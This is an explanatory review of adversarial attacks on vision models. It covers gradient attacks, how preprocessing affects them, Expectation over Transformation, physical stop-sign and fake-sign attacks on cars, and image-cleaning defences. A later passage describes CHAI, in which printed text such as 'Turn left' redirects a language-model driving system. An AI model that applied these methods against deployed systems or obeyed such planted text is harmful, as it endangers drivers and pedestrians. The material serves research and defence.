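# Fixed and adaptive adversarial attacks on deployed AI models: what preprocessing stops and what success rates show

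## Fixed attacks, adaptive attacks and the steps before the model

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make an AI model get it wrong, usually with changes that people barely notice, if at all. Most often, the input is a photograph and the model is a classifier, which gives each picture one label. The attacker shifts many pixels by a few brightness levels, which leaves the picture looking the same but changes its label. Researchers have also made adversarial audio, video, text and malware. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), classifies all of these as evasion attacks, which target a model already in use. Poisoning attacks tamper with a model or its data during training.

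Researchers were already fooling spam filters this way in 2004. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the name "adversarial examples" and reported that, for every network and image tested, a barely visible change could produce a wrong answer. Random noise does far less damage. In a test on handwritten digits, about half were still classified correctly under random noise so heavy that they were hardly readable, while adversarial changes roughly a sixteenth as strong caused every digit to be misclassified.

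In those experiments the altered picture went straight into the model. Most deployed systems first shrink the picture, crop it, round its pixel values or recompress it, and some add further steps as a defence. These steps often stop an attack whose maker did not know about them. They may not stop an attacker who does know, or who can keep trying, so a success rate for one kind of attacker is poor evidence about the other.

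### Limits, access and success rates

Here x is the original input, y is its correct label and f is the model. The perturbation δ is the change that the attacker adds, so the altered input is x′ = x + δ. Most experiments cap the size of each entry of δ at ε. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, ε = 8 lets the attacker make every pixel brighter or darker by up to 8 levels. Other experiments cap the overall (Euclidean) length of δ. Both caps are rough proxies for whether a person would notice the change. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses the per-pixel cap and leaves better measures of visual similarity to future research.

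An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer. A targeted attack needs one particular wrong answer, which is harder.

The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the size of the change. In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the model's internals, including its weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and read the answers, and each input counts as one query. The answers may include confidence scores or only the final label, which gives the attacker much less information. The threat model consists of these assumptions and the attacker's goals and resources.

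An attacker without access to the target can still build the attack on a surrogate, a model the attacker controls, and hope that it transfers. The chance that it will depends on how alike the two models are. Szegedy and colleagues made adversarial digits for each of six small models and fed them to the other five. The resulting error rates ran from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair. Even with two similar networks, examples made on the larger one fooled the smaller 20% of the time, against about 7% in the other direction.

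The usual summary of an experiment is its attack success rate, or ASR:

ASR = attempts that reach the attacker's goal ÷ all attempts

Some authors calculate ASR per input instead of per attempt. If an attacker tries ten times on each of 100 images and succeeds once on each, the ASR is 10% by attempt and 100% by image. The rate also depends on whether it includes images the model misclassified before the attack. Suppose a classifier labels 80 of 100 images correctly before the attack and 20 after it. Its error rate under attack is 80%. If those 20 were all among the original 80, the attack flipped 60 of the 80 correct labels, or 75%.

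### One gradient step, or many

Most attacks find a good δ by adapting the method used to train models. Training uses a loss, written L(f(x), y), which is large when the model does badly at predicting the right answer y. It computes how the loss responds to each weight and adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss. The attacker keeps the weights fixed, computes how the loss responds to each pixel, and adjusts the pixels slightly to raise the loss. The list of those pixel responses is the gradient, written ∇ₓL. A positive entry means that brightening the pixel raises the loss, and a negative entry means that darkening it does.

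The fast gradient sign method, from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, does this once:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y))

The sign function discards how much each pixel matters and keeps only the direction, +1 or −1. The attack then moves every pixel the full distance ε in its harmful direction. The attack needs one backward pass through the network, about as much computation as one training step on that image.

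Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results, to explain why such small changes have such a large effect. If there are n pixel values and the average weight has size m, changing each value by at most ε can move the total by up to ε·m·n. The effect therefore grows with the number of values, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them. Random noise doesn't move the total on average, because its positive and negative effects cancel. For a linear model, no other perturbation within the limit does more damage than the one this method finds. On a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, the method raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

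Neural networks are only roughly linear. The gradient at x describes the loss close to x, and by the time every pixel has moved by ε the description may be out of date. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, therefore took many small steps and recomputed the gradient after each:

xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(xₖ), y))), starting from x₀ = x

Here α is the step size, and "clip" keeps each pixel within ε of its original value and inside the valid range. With α set to one brightness level and ε to 16, the paper's rule for the number of steps gave 20. On the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the single-step attack halved the classifier's accuracy at the smallest ε tested. The iterative attack fooled the classifier more often, with finer perturbations, for ε up to about 48.

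Mądry and colleagues started the same procedure from random points within the limit. This version is called projected gradient descent (PGD), and according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) it is still the standard benchmark attack. In their tests, the loss rose quickly and then levelled off after a small number of steps, and runs from 100,000 random points around the same image ended at very similar loss values. They conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients would do much better. These results apply to a known model under a fixed limit, where an attack whose loss has levelled off gains little from another thousand steps.

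### Two meanings of "one-shot"

People call the fast gradient sign method a one-shot attack because it takes a single gradient step. Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that its designers wanted speed, so its failure against a model is weak evidence that the model is safe. "One-shot" also has a largely unrelated meaning, easily confused with the first, in which the attacker sends the input once without adjusting it to the target system.

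An attack can take many steps and still be fixed. Suppose an attacker runs 1,000 steps of PGD on a laptop, saves the picture and uploads it to a service whose preprocessing played no part in the computation. This attack is fixed because every step used only the attacker's own copy of a model. Even a single gradient step is an adaptive attack if the attacker computes it through the target's actual preprocessing.

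Athalye, Carlini and Wagner's *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence has been completely specified, by an attacker who knows the defence and is limited only by the threat model. NIST also defines adaptive attacks by what the attacker knows, and places them under white-box attacks. Both definitions suit the testing of published defences, but they fit less well when an attacker knows nothing about the defence and keeps adjusting to its answers. That attacker is also adapting, so "adaptive" in the wider sense covers both cases.

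Whether an attack is adaptive depends on the target as well as on the algorithm. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that almost no defence papers tested against adaptive attacks in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. They then defeated all thirteen recent defences they examined, most of which had been through such a test. A common fault was that the defenders had reused an attack designed for an earlier defence, which made it in effect a fixed attack against the new one.

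"Iterative refinement", the usual phrase for what makes adaptive attacks strong, has a similar problem. It runs together three things that an attacker can have separately:

- More optimisation steps. These cost computing time and need a model to work on, either the target itself or a surrogate.
- A model of the preprocessing. The attacker includes the resizing, compression or other defence in the calculation, which takes knowledge of what the system does, or a good guess.
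- Feedback from the target. The attacker sends an attempt, reads the label, score or text that comes back, and uses it to make the next one.

The distinction matters in practice because different measures block different things. Limiting queries cuts off feedback but doesn't stop an attacker who has downloaded the whole system. Keeping the preprocessing secret hampers an attacker who would have modelled it, but only until they work it out through queries. So when an attack gets past a defence that stopped an earlier one, it helps to know whether it succeeded through query feedback, a copy of the system or a model of the preprocessing.

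More queries do not readily make up for ignoring the preprocessing. In *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2023) ran query attacks on a classifier behind either resizing or JPEG compression and measured how large a perturbation each attack needed. Progress levelled off after about 10,000 queries. Attacks that ignored the preprocessing never reached perturbations as small as those of attacks that accounted for it, although both received the same feedback. Extra optimization steps can even make an attack less robust. Kurakin and colleagues found that iterative perturbations survived printing and photographing less well than single-step ones.

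### What happens to a picture on its way in

Software processes an image file in several steps before it reaches the model. It decodes the JPEG or PNG into a grid of pixels, resizes the grid, often crops it, and converts the values to the numerical range the model expects. At some point it also quantises the values, or rounds them to whole levels, usually 256. The documentation of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, gives a typical sequence for the ResNet-50 classifier: resizing the image to 256 pixels, keeping the central 224 by 224, rescaling the values to between 0 and 1, and normalising them by a fixed average and spread.

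A deployed system applies preprocessing steps t to an input image x before passing it to the model f, so its output is f(t(x)). If an attacker adds a perturbation δ to the image, the attack's success depends on f(t(x + δ)). An attacker who has worked only on f knows that the perturbed image fools f when it arrives unchanged, but the preprocessing changes it first.

Each preprocessing step discards different information. Rounding to whole levels removes any change of less than half a level, if the original values were whole numbers. Cropping a 256-pixel square to 224 discards 23% of the pixels, along with any changes the attacker made to them. Sitawarin and colleagues found that attacks unaware of the crop needed perturbations 8 to 16% larger, close to the 14% expected if the attack had spread its changes evenly over the whole square. Resizing can discard far more. The simplest method, nearest-neighbour,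 keeps one pixel from each block, so shrinking a 1,024-pixel square to 224 keeps about 5% of the pixels. Smoother methods take weighted averages of neighbouring pixels.

Resizing by any of these standard methods is a linear operation, at least before rounding, and for a linear operation

t(x + δ) = t(x) + t(δ)

The model receives the shrunken picture plus the shrunken perturbation, t(δ). If t(δ) is close to zero, shrinking has removed the attack, however strong δ was at full size.

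Current commercial models also have pipelines of this kind, which vary by model and setting. Anthropic's Claude documentation page *Coordinates and bounding boxes* states that the standard resolution tier shrinks a 1920 by 1080 pixel screenshot to 1456 by 819, while the high-resolution tier keeps it at full size. Under OpenAI's published rules for GPT-6 Astra, the same screenshot keeps its dimensions by default but shrinks to fit within 512 by 512 pixels if the developer chooses the "low" detail setting. The same file can therefore reach different models, or the same model in two applications, as noticeably different images, and an attacker may not know which setting an application uses.

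### Four pixels

An image of four pixels in a row is enough to show the effect. Preprocessing averages the first two pixels and the last two, and the model's score is the first average minus the second. A positive score means class A and a negative score means class B. The attacker may change each pixel by up to 8.

Suppose the attacker does not know about the averaging and works on a surrogate that reads the four pixels directly, adding the first and third and subtracting the second and fourth. Its gradient signs are (+1, −1, +1, −1), so the best perturbation against it is 8·(+1, −1, +1, −1), which moves its score by 32. The real pipeline averages each +8 with a −8, so the averages do not change.

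An attacker who includes the averaging when computing the gradient gets a different result. Raising either of the first two pixels by one level raises the score by a half, and raising either of the last two lowers it by a half, so the gradient's signs are (+1, +1, −1, −1). The perturbation 8·(+1, +1, −1, −1) still changes each pixel by 8 levels, but it raises the first average by 8 and lowers the second by 8, which raises the score by 16.

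| Input | Four pixels | Two averages | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100, 104, 110, 106 | 102, 108 | −6 (class B) |
| Fixed attack | 108, 96, 118, 98 | 102, 108 | −6 (class B) |
| Pipeline-aware attack | 108, 112, 102, 98 | 110, 100 | +10 (class A) |

Modelling the preprocessing accounts for the entire difference between the two attacks here. The successful attack took a single gradient step and used no feedback. More steps would not have helped the fixed attack, because the surrogate's gradient has the same signs everywhere, so a thousand clipped steps produce the same ineffective perturbation as one.

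An attacker who knows nothing about the averaging but can read the score can find the sign of each pixel's effect by raising one pixel at a time by 8. The score rises by 4 for each of the first two pixels and falls by 4 for each of the last two. This takes five queries, including one for the original image. If the system returns only the label, the same queries don't reveal the signs, because the score stays below zero every time and the answer is always class B. The attacker would need larger trial changes or a starting point nearer the boundary between the classes.

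The example is simpler than real systems. Its fixed perturbation cancels completely because the surrogate was a bad match for the target. A perturbation of 8·(+1, +1, +1, −1) would have kept half its effect, and one should usually expect some of the effect to survive resizing. The example's model is also linear, so one step is enough, whereas in a deep network the gradient changes as the image changes, so extra steps help. Averaging has a simple gradient, but the output of rounding stays flat and then jumps, so its exact gradient is zero almost everywhere and the attacker has to use a smooth approximation instead. The attacker in the example also knew t exactly, while in some real systems t is secret or changes at random from one query to the next.

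## Printed images and stop signs

Printing an image and photographing it adds preprocessing that nobody can specify exactly. The printer shifts the colours, the lens blurs them, the light changes, and two photographs of the same page never line up pixel for pixel. In 2016 researchers did not know whether an adversarial example could still work after these changes, and over the next two years they reached conflicting conclusions.

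### Photographing a printed page

Kurakin and colleagues made adversarial versions of ImageNet photographs for Inception v3, an image classifier whose weights they had, and printed them alongside the clean originals on an office printer. They photographed the pages with a handheld phone, in ordinary indoor light and from roughly straight ahead. Software then used codes in the corners of each page to straighten the photograph and crop every picture back to its original shape. A sign at the roadside would not be aligned and cropped this precisely.

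To score the results they defined the destruction rate, the share of successful attacks that a transformation undoes:

d = images the model gets right when clean, wrong after the attack and right again after the transformation ÷ images it gets right when clean and wrong after the attack

If an attack flips 50 correct answers on the computer and photographing the images restores 20 of them, the destruction rate d is 40%. The measure excludes images on which the attack failed, so a weak attack can still have a low destruction rate. It also counts mistakes that photographing alone would have caused as attack successes. Photographing clean images lowered accuracy by 1 to 23 percentage points, depending on the batch.

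Each setting used 102 images. One series took them at random. For the other, the researchers selected images that the model got right when clean and got wrong, with at least 80% confidence, after the attack. An attacker who has the model can make the same selection before printing anything. Besides the single-step and iterative attacks, they tried a targeted version that steps towards whichever class the model considers least likely. These are the results for the largest perturbation, ε = 16:

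| Attack | Accuracy on files | Accuracy on photos | Destruction rate, random images | Destruction rate, selected images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% | 5.1% |
| Iterative | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% | 60.0% |
| Iterative, least likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% | 87.5% |

Printing and photographing the images reversed the ranking of the attacks. The least-likely-class attack left the model with almost no correct answers on the image files, but the model still classified most of the photographs correctly. The single-step attack did about as much damage to the photographs as to the files. The size of the perturbation also mattered. At ε = 2, photographing the prints undid 61% of the successful single-step attacks.

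Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterative attacks depend on precise combinations of pixel values, which photographing an image disrupts. Their best evidence, in the last two columns, is that when they selected the images on which the attack was most confident, the single-step attack survived photographing more often and the iterative attacks less often, as one would expect if high confidence came from such combinations. They did not test the explanation directly, and the samples are small. The 12.5% in the first row is based on roughly 50 images.

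They also applied simpler transformations one at a time to 1,000 images. Changing the brightness or contrast undid fewer than 5% of the single-step and basic iterative attacks, and fewer than 20% of the least-likely-class ones. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid far more, as many as 80 to 90% for the iterative methods, but none removed every adversarial example.

All of these attacks were fixed with respect to the camera, because the calculation behind them did not model it. The researchers therefore treated the success rates as a lower bound on what an attacker who did model the camera could achieve. They also tested some of the printed pictures on a phone app that ran a different model, and its labels changed from right to wrong, but this was a demonstration and they did not measure a success rate.

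### Stop signs at two distances

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, argued that adversarial examples pose little danger to cars because a car's camera is moving, unlike one held still in front of a printed page. They worked mainly with YOLO, an object detector, which has to find objects in a scene as well as label them.

They made adversarial signs against the detector from 100 photographs of stop signs, using the single-step attack, the iterative attack and L-BFGS, the optimisation method from Szegedy and colleagues' 2013 experiments. To make the single-step attack more likely to succeed, they set its ε at 51, three times the largest value that Kurakin and colleagues had printed. They made 30 more sets of signs against a separate traffic-sign classifier. Then they printed everything on A4 paper and photographed it from 0.5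 m and 1.5 m, which for such small signs is like seeing a real one from a few metres away. They ran the detector on all the photographs, so the signs made against the classifier could fool it only if the attack transferred.

| Made against | Attack | Signs detected at 0.5 m | Signs detected at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | None (clean signs) | 65% | 28% |
| Detector | Single-step | 57% | 29% |
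| Detector | Iterative | 29% | 27% |
| Detector | L-BFGS | 34% | 33% |
| Classifier | None (clean signs) | 67% | 30% |
| Classifier | Single-step | 47% | 7% |
| Classifier | Iterative | 40% | 20% |
| Classifier | L-BFGS | 67% | 34% |

For iterative attacks on the detector, the destruction rate rose from 32% at 0.5 m to 86% at 1.5 m because the pattern was too fine for the camera to resolve from farther away. But signs made with a single-step attack on the classifier became more effective with distance, and their destruction rate fell from 70% to 22%. Lu and colleagues attribute this to a coarser pattern. They argue that each perturbation works best at a particular distance and weakens when the camera is nearer or farther.

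The main weakness of this experiment is that the detector performed poorly on clean signs. At 1.5 m it found only 28% of them, which would make a car dangerous even without an attack. It found 27% of the signs altered by the iterative attack, so the attack had no visible effect at that distance, but there were also few detections for it to prevent.

Kurakin and colleagues' finding that single-step perturbations survive a camera better than iterative ones also doesn't always hold. At 0.5 m, the single-step signs made against the detector had a destruction rate of 78%, compared with 32% for the iterative ones. The larger perturbations, the coarser steps (10 brightness levels at a time instead of 1) and the different kind of model may all have contributed to the different result.

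Lu and colleagues also fixed larger printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera behind the windscreen. The detector rarely misread the printed signs. It labelled one adversarial sign a sports ball in two frames and got it right in the others. They therefore argued that a car could take a majority vote over recent frames. They conceded that their attack on the detector was not ideal, because much of it targeted outputs unrelated to recognising a stop sign.

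None of the attacks accounted for distance or angle, so their failure was weak evidence that an attack designed to do so would also fail. Lu and colleagues recognized this and asked whether anyone could construct an example that worked under most viewing conditions. They wrote that adversarial examples might be a curiosity if no one could.

### Optimising over many views

An answer was already circulating in 2017. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced Expectation over Transformation, or EOT, which optimises the attack for a whole range of views at once. The attacker first chooses a distribution T of transformations, such as rotations, changes of scale, lighting and camera noise. The attack then looks for the altered image x′ that does best on average over T:

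maximise over x′: E over t ~ T of [ log P(y* | t(x′)) − λ · ‖LAB(t(x′)) − LAB(t(x))‖₂ ]

Here y* is the wrong class the attacker wants, P is the probability the model assigns to it, and E is the average over transformations t drawn from T. The second term penalises visible change. It measures the distance between the two pictures after the transformation, as the camera would record them, in LAB, a colour space in which distances roughly match the differences people see. The constant λ sets the weight of this penalty.

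The attack can't compute that average exactly because T contains infinitely many transformations, so it estimates the average by sampling. At each step it draws some transformations at random, applies them to the current x′, computes the gradient through each transformation and the model, and moves x′ in the average direction. A pattern that works from only one angle helps little, because the next draw will probably include other angles.

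The same procedure works for solid objects. Here x is the coloured texture on the object's surface, and t renders the object in a random pose. For a fixed pose, each rendered pixel is a weighted sum of texture pixels plus a constant, so the gradient is as easy to compute as it is for resizing. Athalye and colleagues used batches of 40 views, with at least 8 new poses at every step.

"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" reports attacks on Inception v3 made with full access to the model's weights. The attacks included 1,000 flat adversarial images, each with a random target class and each tested under 1,000 random transformations. On average, the model chose the target class in 96.4% of tests. For 200 simulated objects, the average was 83.4%, though the rate was much lower for some.

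They also 3D-printed two of the objects, a turtle and a baseball. The printer reproduced colours badly, so they included random colour errors in T, along with lighting from half to twice the normal brightness. They took 100 photographs of each object from many viewpoints. The model classified the turtle as a rifle, as intended, in 82 photographs, gave another wrong answer in 16 and was right in 2. It classified the baseball as an espresso in 59, gave another wrong answer in 31 and was right in 10. It misclassified none of the photographs of unaltered prints of the two objects.

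This method needs no feedback from the deployed target. The attackers ran the optimisation on their own copy of the model with simulated views, and the printed turtle stayed the same whatever the camera recorded. The optimisation took many steps, as it had for Kurakin and colleagues, whose attack became more fragile as a result. The later attack differed by including an approximate model of printing and photographing in the optimisation.

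The method generally needs a larger perturbation to cover a wider range of transformations, and it isn't guaranteed to work for views outside that range. Some transformations defeat any perturbation, such as one that replaces every pixel with a random value. The method works well against milder randomness, and researchers soon used it against defences that alter each input at random.

The turtle result therefore resolved Lu and colleagues' question for angle and lighting, but much less fully for distance. The camera distance for the printed objects ranged from 2.5 to 3.0 units, so the farthest view was only 1.2 times as far as the nearest. Lu and colleagues had tripled the distance, and a car's distance from a stop sign falls more than tenfold as it approaches from 45 m to 4 m. The turtle also fooled a classifier, whereas a car needs a detector and a further step that turns detections into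 driving decisions.

### From a missed detection to a missed stop

Later attacks on road signs adopted EOT and varied the size of the sign to simulate different distances. Many did well by their own measure, which was usually the share of video frames in which a detector missed the sign. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, checked whether a car would actually fail to stop.

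Researchers printed full-size stop signs with attacks from three earlier papers, filmed them outdoors at distances from 45 m down to 4 m, and measured how often each of four detectors found them. They then fed those detection rates into a driving simulator with object tracking, planning and braking. Measured per frame, the attacks' success rates ranged from 5% to 71% across five combinations of attack and detector. In the simulator, the car stopped every time, in ten runs at each of three speeds from 25 to 35 mph.

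Part of the explanation is that the 71% is an average over nine distance ranges, and in the five farthest ranges the detector never found the clean sign either. Tracking accounts for much of the rest, because a tracker keeps an object on record through brief gaps in detection. One setting from Baidu's Apollo driving software drops an object only after six missed frames in a row. If an attack hides the sign in 60% of frames, independently of one another, the chance that a given six frames all miss it is under 5%. The attacks also tended to be weakest close to the sign. At 30 mph the car needed about 15 m to brake, and between 15 and 20 m one detector still found an attacked sign in 90% of frames.

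Wang and colleagues then built this knowledge into an attack called SysAdv. It samples sign sizes in the proportions that a moving car's camera would record, and concentrates on the distances between where the detector first finds a clean sign and where the car must start braking. The share of runs in which the car failed to stop rose from zero to about 70% on average. In a further test at 35 mph, with three tracker settings and two braking rates, the failure rate averaged about 98%, against 18% for the original attack. The earlier attacks' zero therefore depended partly on how the simulated car was set up, but the improvement held across all the settings. SysAdv still received no feedback from the car, but it modelled more of what happened after the camera.

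The simulator dropped detections randomly in each frame, at the measured rates. Lu and colleagues had observed that misses caused by an attack tend to be consistent, while ordinary detector errors are scattered. If real misses come in runs, a tracker would lose the sign more often than it did in the simulation, which may therefore have understated the effect of the weaker attacks.

High speed can also hamper a defence. *AdROD* (2026), which proposes a more robust detector for driving, tested a SysAdv patch on a simulated stop sign. The car began to stop only after detecting the sign in at least three frames within a short time, two of them consecutive. At high speed, the sign appeared in too few frames for the defence to start tracking it and switch on.

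### Tests on commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system. Its signs consistently fooled a production car in real driving, but testing one car couldn't establish how common the weakness was. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four popular car models from 2023 and 2024. They reproduced the three published sign-hiding attacks that had transferred between AI models in physical tests, built each attack on two surrogate detectors, and drove the cars past the altered stop and speed-limit signs.

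Only 2 of the 30 combinations worked, or 6.67%, although the original papers had reported an average transfer rate of 51.6% on research models. Both worked against the same car's stop-sign recognition, in all three runs. The published rates also didn't predict which attack would do best. The attack with the highest reported transfer rate, 89.8%, failed on every car, while one of the two successes came from the attack with the lowest, 18.9%.

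Wang and colleagues found a design in three of the four cars that may explain part of the gap. They call it spatial memorisation: once the system had detected a sign, it kept the detection until the car had passed that place. When they showed a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot, the car still displayed the sign.

Suppose a sign stays in view for m periods, each long enough for the car to store a detection, and an attack succeeds in each period with probability p. An attack that hides a real sign must succeed every time, while one that makes a false sign appear needs to succeed only once:

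hiding: pᵐ  appearing: 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

With p = 0.5 and m = 5, the hiding attack succeeds about 3% of the time and the appearing attack about 97%. Averaging over frames would give both a success rate of 50%.

Memorisation can't fully explain why the attacks failed. The one car that showed no memorisation resisted all six attacks tried on it, and the car that the attacks did fool had the feature. Much of the result is probably due to attacks not transferring to the cars' models. The test conditions also favoured the cars, because driving slowly gave them many more chances to detect the sign at least once. For safety, the researchers drove at 5 mph, so a 50 m approach took about 22 seconds, compared with less than 4 seconds at 30 mph.

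Attacks that show cars a false sign have succeeded much more often, as the formula would suggest. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to produce pictures that look like street art or advertising but that a detector mistakes for a traffic sign. They tested a fake 5 km/h limit and a fake "children crossing" sign on vehicles from two leading brands, driving past ten times in each arrangement and clearing the system's memory between runs. The false sign appeared on the car's display in 97% of runs. This was also a transfer attack, prepared on a surrogate with EOT. Its success rate averaged 82.7% in simulated tests against eight detectors. An earlier fake-sign attack had succeeded 98.6% of the time on its own surrogate but no more than about 20% on any other detector.

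A car can show a false sign on its dashboard without stopping for it. In a driving simulator, the pictures from Ma and colleagues made the car stop in all ten runs, while three earlier versions of the attack never did. The new pictures worked from up to 30 m away. One of the earlier versions worked only from about 15 m, which left the car too little time to react.

Persistence also mattered in another simulated test. In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) used EOT to disguise a stop-sign pattern as a red flower and put it on pedestrians' T-shirts. The pattern stopped the car when it was the size of a real sign and mounted on a pole. On one pedestrian's shirt, it was too small and failed in all ten runs. It also failed when two people stood still, each wearing half of it. When the two walked at the car's pace and kept the halves lined up for its camera,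 the car stopped in up to half the runs. Walking this way requires a slow car and careful coordination.

Newer driving systems that use language models have a different weakness because they can read text. The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* describes an attack called CHAI, in which a printed sign carries an instruction such as "Turn left". It succeeded in 81.8% of tests on DriveLM, a driving system built on a model that handles both images and text. The attack uses visible text rather than a hidden perturbation, and it is adaptive in a way that the printed turtle was not, because another language model proposes wording and refines it through feedback, and a second stage adjusts the colours, size and placement. According to Ismail (2026), in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, DriveLM followed the word "Proceed" in yellow on a darker green but not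 in black on neon green. The driving tests used simulations and a miniature robotic car, and Ismail does not think the attack necessarily endangers vehicles now on the road.

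## Defences that clean the image before classification

Printing and photographing a picture damages a perturbation by accident, but engineers can also do it deliberately by altering every picture before the classifier sees it. The alteration should destroy the perturbation and leave the subject recognisable. A model's owner can often add this step without retraining, and doesn't have to guess which attack will come. Several of these defences did very well against fixed attacks but failed, some completely, once researchers took them into account when computing the attack.

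### Crops, patches and random borders

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, compared five such steps on ImageNet:

- Cropping and rescaling takes 30 random crops of 90 by 90 pixels from a 224-pixel picture, enlarges each to full size and averages the model's 30 predictions.
- Bit-depth reduction rounds each colour value to 3 bits, which leaves 8 levels instead of 256.
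- JPEG compression saves the picture at quality 75 out of 100 and opens it again.
- Total variance minimisation throws away about half the pixel values at random and builds the smoothest picture that fits the rest.
- Image quilting rebuilds the picture from small patches of clean photographs.

Total variance minimisation looks for the picture z that makes this sum smallest:

‖m ⊙ (z − x′)‖₂ + λ · TV(z)

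Here x′ is the input image, m is 1 for each pixel value the software keeps and 0 for the others, and ⊙ denotes pixel-by-pixel multiplication. TV(z) adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, and λ sets its weight. A faint speckle adds many small differences between neighbours, so reproducing it tends to increase the TV term more than it reduces the first term.

Quilting replaces each patch of 5 by 5 pixels in the incoming picture with one of the most similar patches from a collection of a million, taken from the ImageNet training set. The result contains none of the attacker's pixels, although those pixels still influence which patches the software picks.

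The attacker in these tests had the classifier's weights but did not know about the cleaning step, so the attacks were fixed. Without a defence, the ResNet-50 classifier was 76% accurate on clean pictures, and each of the four attack methods fooled it at least 80% of the time. With cropping, it classified 40 to 60% of the attacked pictures correctly, and with total variance minimisation or quilting, 30 to 40%.

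Guo and colleagues then retrained the network on cleaned pictures and reused the attacks they had computed on the original network. Quilting now withstood 80 to 90% of them. The best combination, which put cropping, total variance minimisation and quilting in front of a different network, classified about 71% of images correctly under every attack, compared with 75% under none. But when they computed new attacks on the retrained network, still without accounting for the cleaning step, accuracy was 50% at best, and JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction did badly.

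"Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations" left attacks designed for the cleaning step to future work, and argued that they would be hard to build. An attacker can compute a gradient through a simple filter, but not easily through quilting, which rebuilds the image by picking patches from a list. Quilting and total variance minimisation also make random choices, so a perturbation has to work for all the images that might result.

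Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, relied on randomness alone. Their defence enlarges a 299-pixel picture to a random size of up to 330 pixels, then adds a black border of random placement to bring it to 331. This allows 12,528 different combinations of size and position. It needs no retraining and cost less than 3 percentage points of accuracy on clean pictures. They tested it on ImageNet pictures that all their networks had classified correctly. These are the accuracies for Inception v3:

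| Attack | No defence | Defence, attack ignores it | Defence, attack covers 21 combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step, ε = 10 | 33.0% | 52.4% | 32.8% |
| DeepFool | 0% | 98.3% | 81.3% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0% | 96.9% | 62.9% |

DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack are iterative. In the last column, the attacker knew about the defence and optimised against 21 fixed combinations at once, on a smaller sample of 500 pictures.

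Xie and colleagues also found that a very small resize could undo the iterative attacks. They computed attacks on images of 330 by 330 pixels, then enlarged the results to 331 by 331. Inception v3's accuracy under the iterative Carlini–Wagner attack rose from 2.6% to 97.8%, but under the single-step attack it rose only from 36.4% to 51.0%.

Xie and colleagues blame overfitting to one exact arrangement of pixels, as Kurakin and colleagues did with their printed pictures. The choice of attacks probably contributed too. DeepFool searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and the Carlini–Wagner attack also penalises size, so both tend to stop just across the boundary between two classes, where almost any disturbance can restore the original label. The single-step attack always uses its full allowance of ε, and an iterative attack that did the same would have been a harder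 test.

Xie and colleagues also entered the defence in a contest at the NIPS 2017 machine-learning conference, combining it with a network that other researchers had hardened by training it on adversarial examples. The entry scored 0.924 out of 1 against 156 attacks and came second among 107 teams. The hardened network alone scored 0.773 and came 56th. Every defence faced the same altered pictures, so the contest measured resistance to fixed attacks. Xie and colleagues called an attack that covered all 12,528 combinations "computationally impossible".

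### When cleaning helps less

Even against fixed attacks, the benefit of cleaning depends on the model that classifies the image. In *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems*, Mukta, Sanjida and colleagues (2026) note that early tests used large networks, while phones, cameras and other small devices mostly run depthwise-separable ones, which save computation by filtering each channel of an image separately before mixing the channels. They attacked 500 pictures with the single-step method and tried six kinds of cleaning. At the smallest ε, the best setting rescued 52% of the attacked pictures on ResNet50, compared with 26% and 0.6% on two small networks, MobileNetV2 and EfficientNetB0.

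The gap between the first two networks is large enough to take seriously, though it rests on one attack and one network of each kind. The perturbation was also tiny: an ε of 0.001 on a scale from −1 to 1 is about an eighth of one brightness level, and saving the picture as an ordinary file would normally erase it. At ten times that size, every kind of cleaning rescued less than 9% on MobileNetV2.

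The EfficientNetB0 result may be an error. The measured similarity between clean and attacked images for that model stayed at the same very low value at every ε. Mukta and colleagues attribute this to the model's internal scaling of its inputs. They left the model out of their comparison of image quality but kept its recovery figures. If the attacked images reached the classifier on the wrong scale, no cleaning could have made it classify them correctly.

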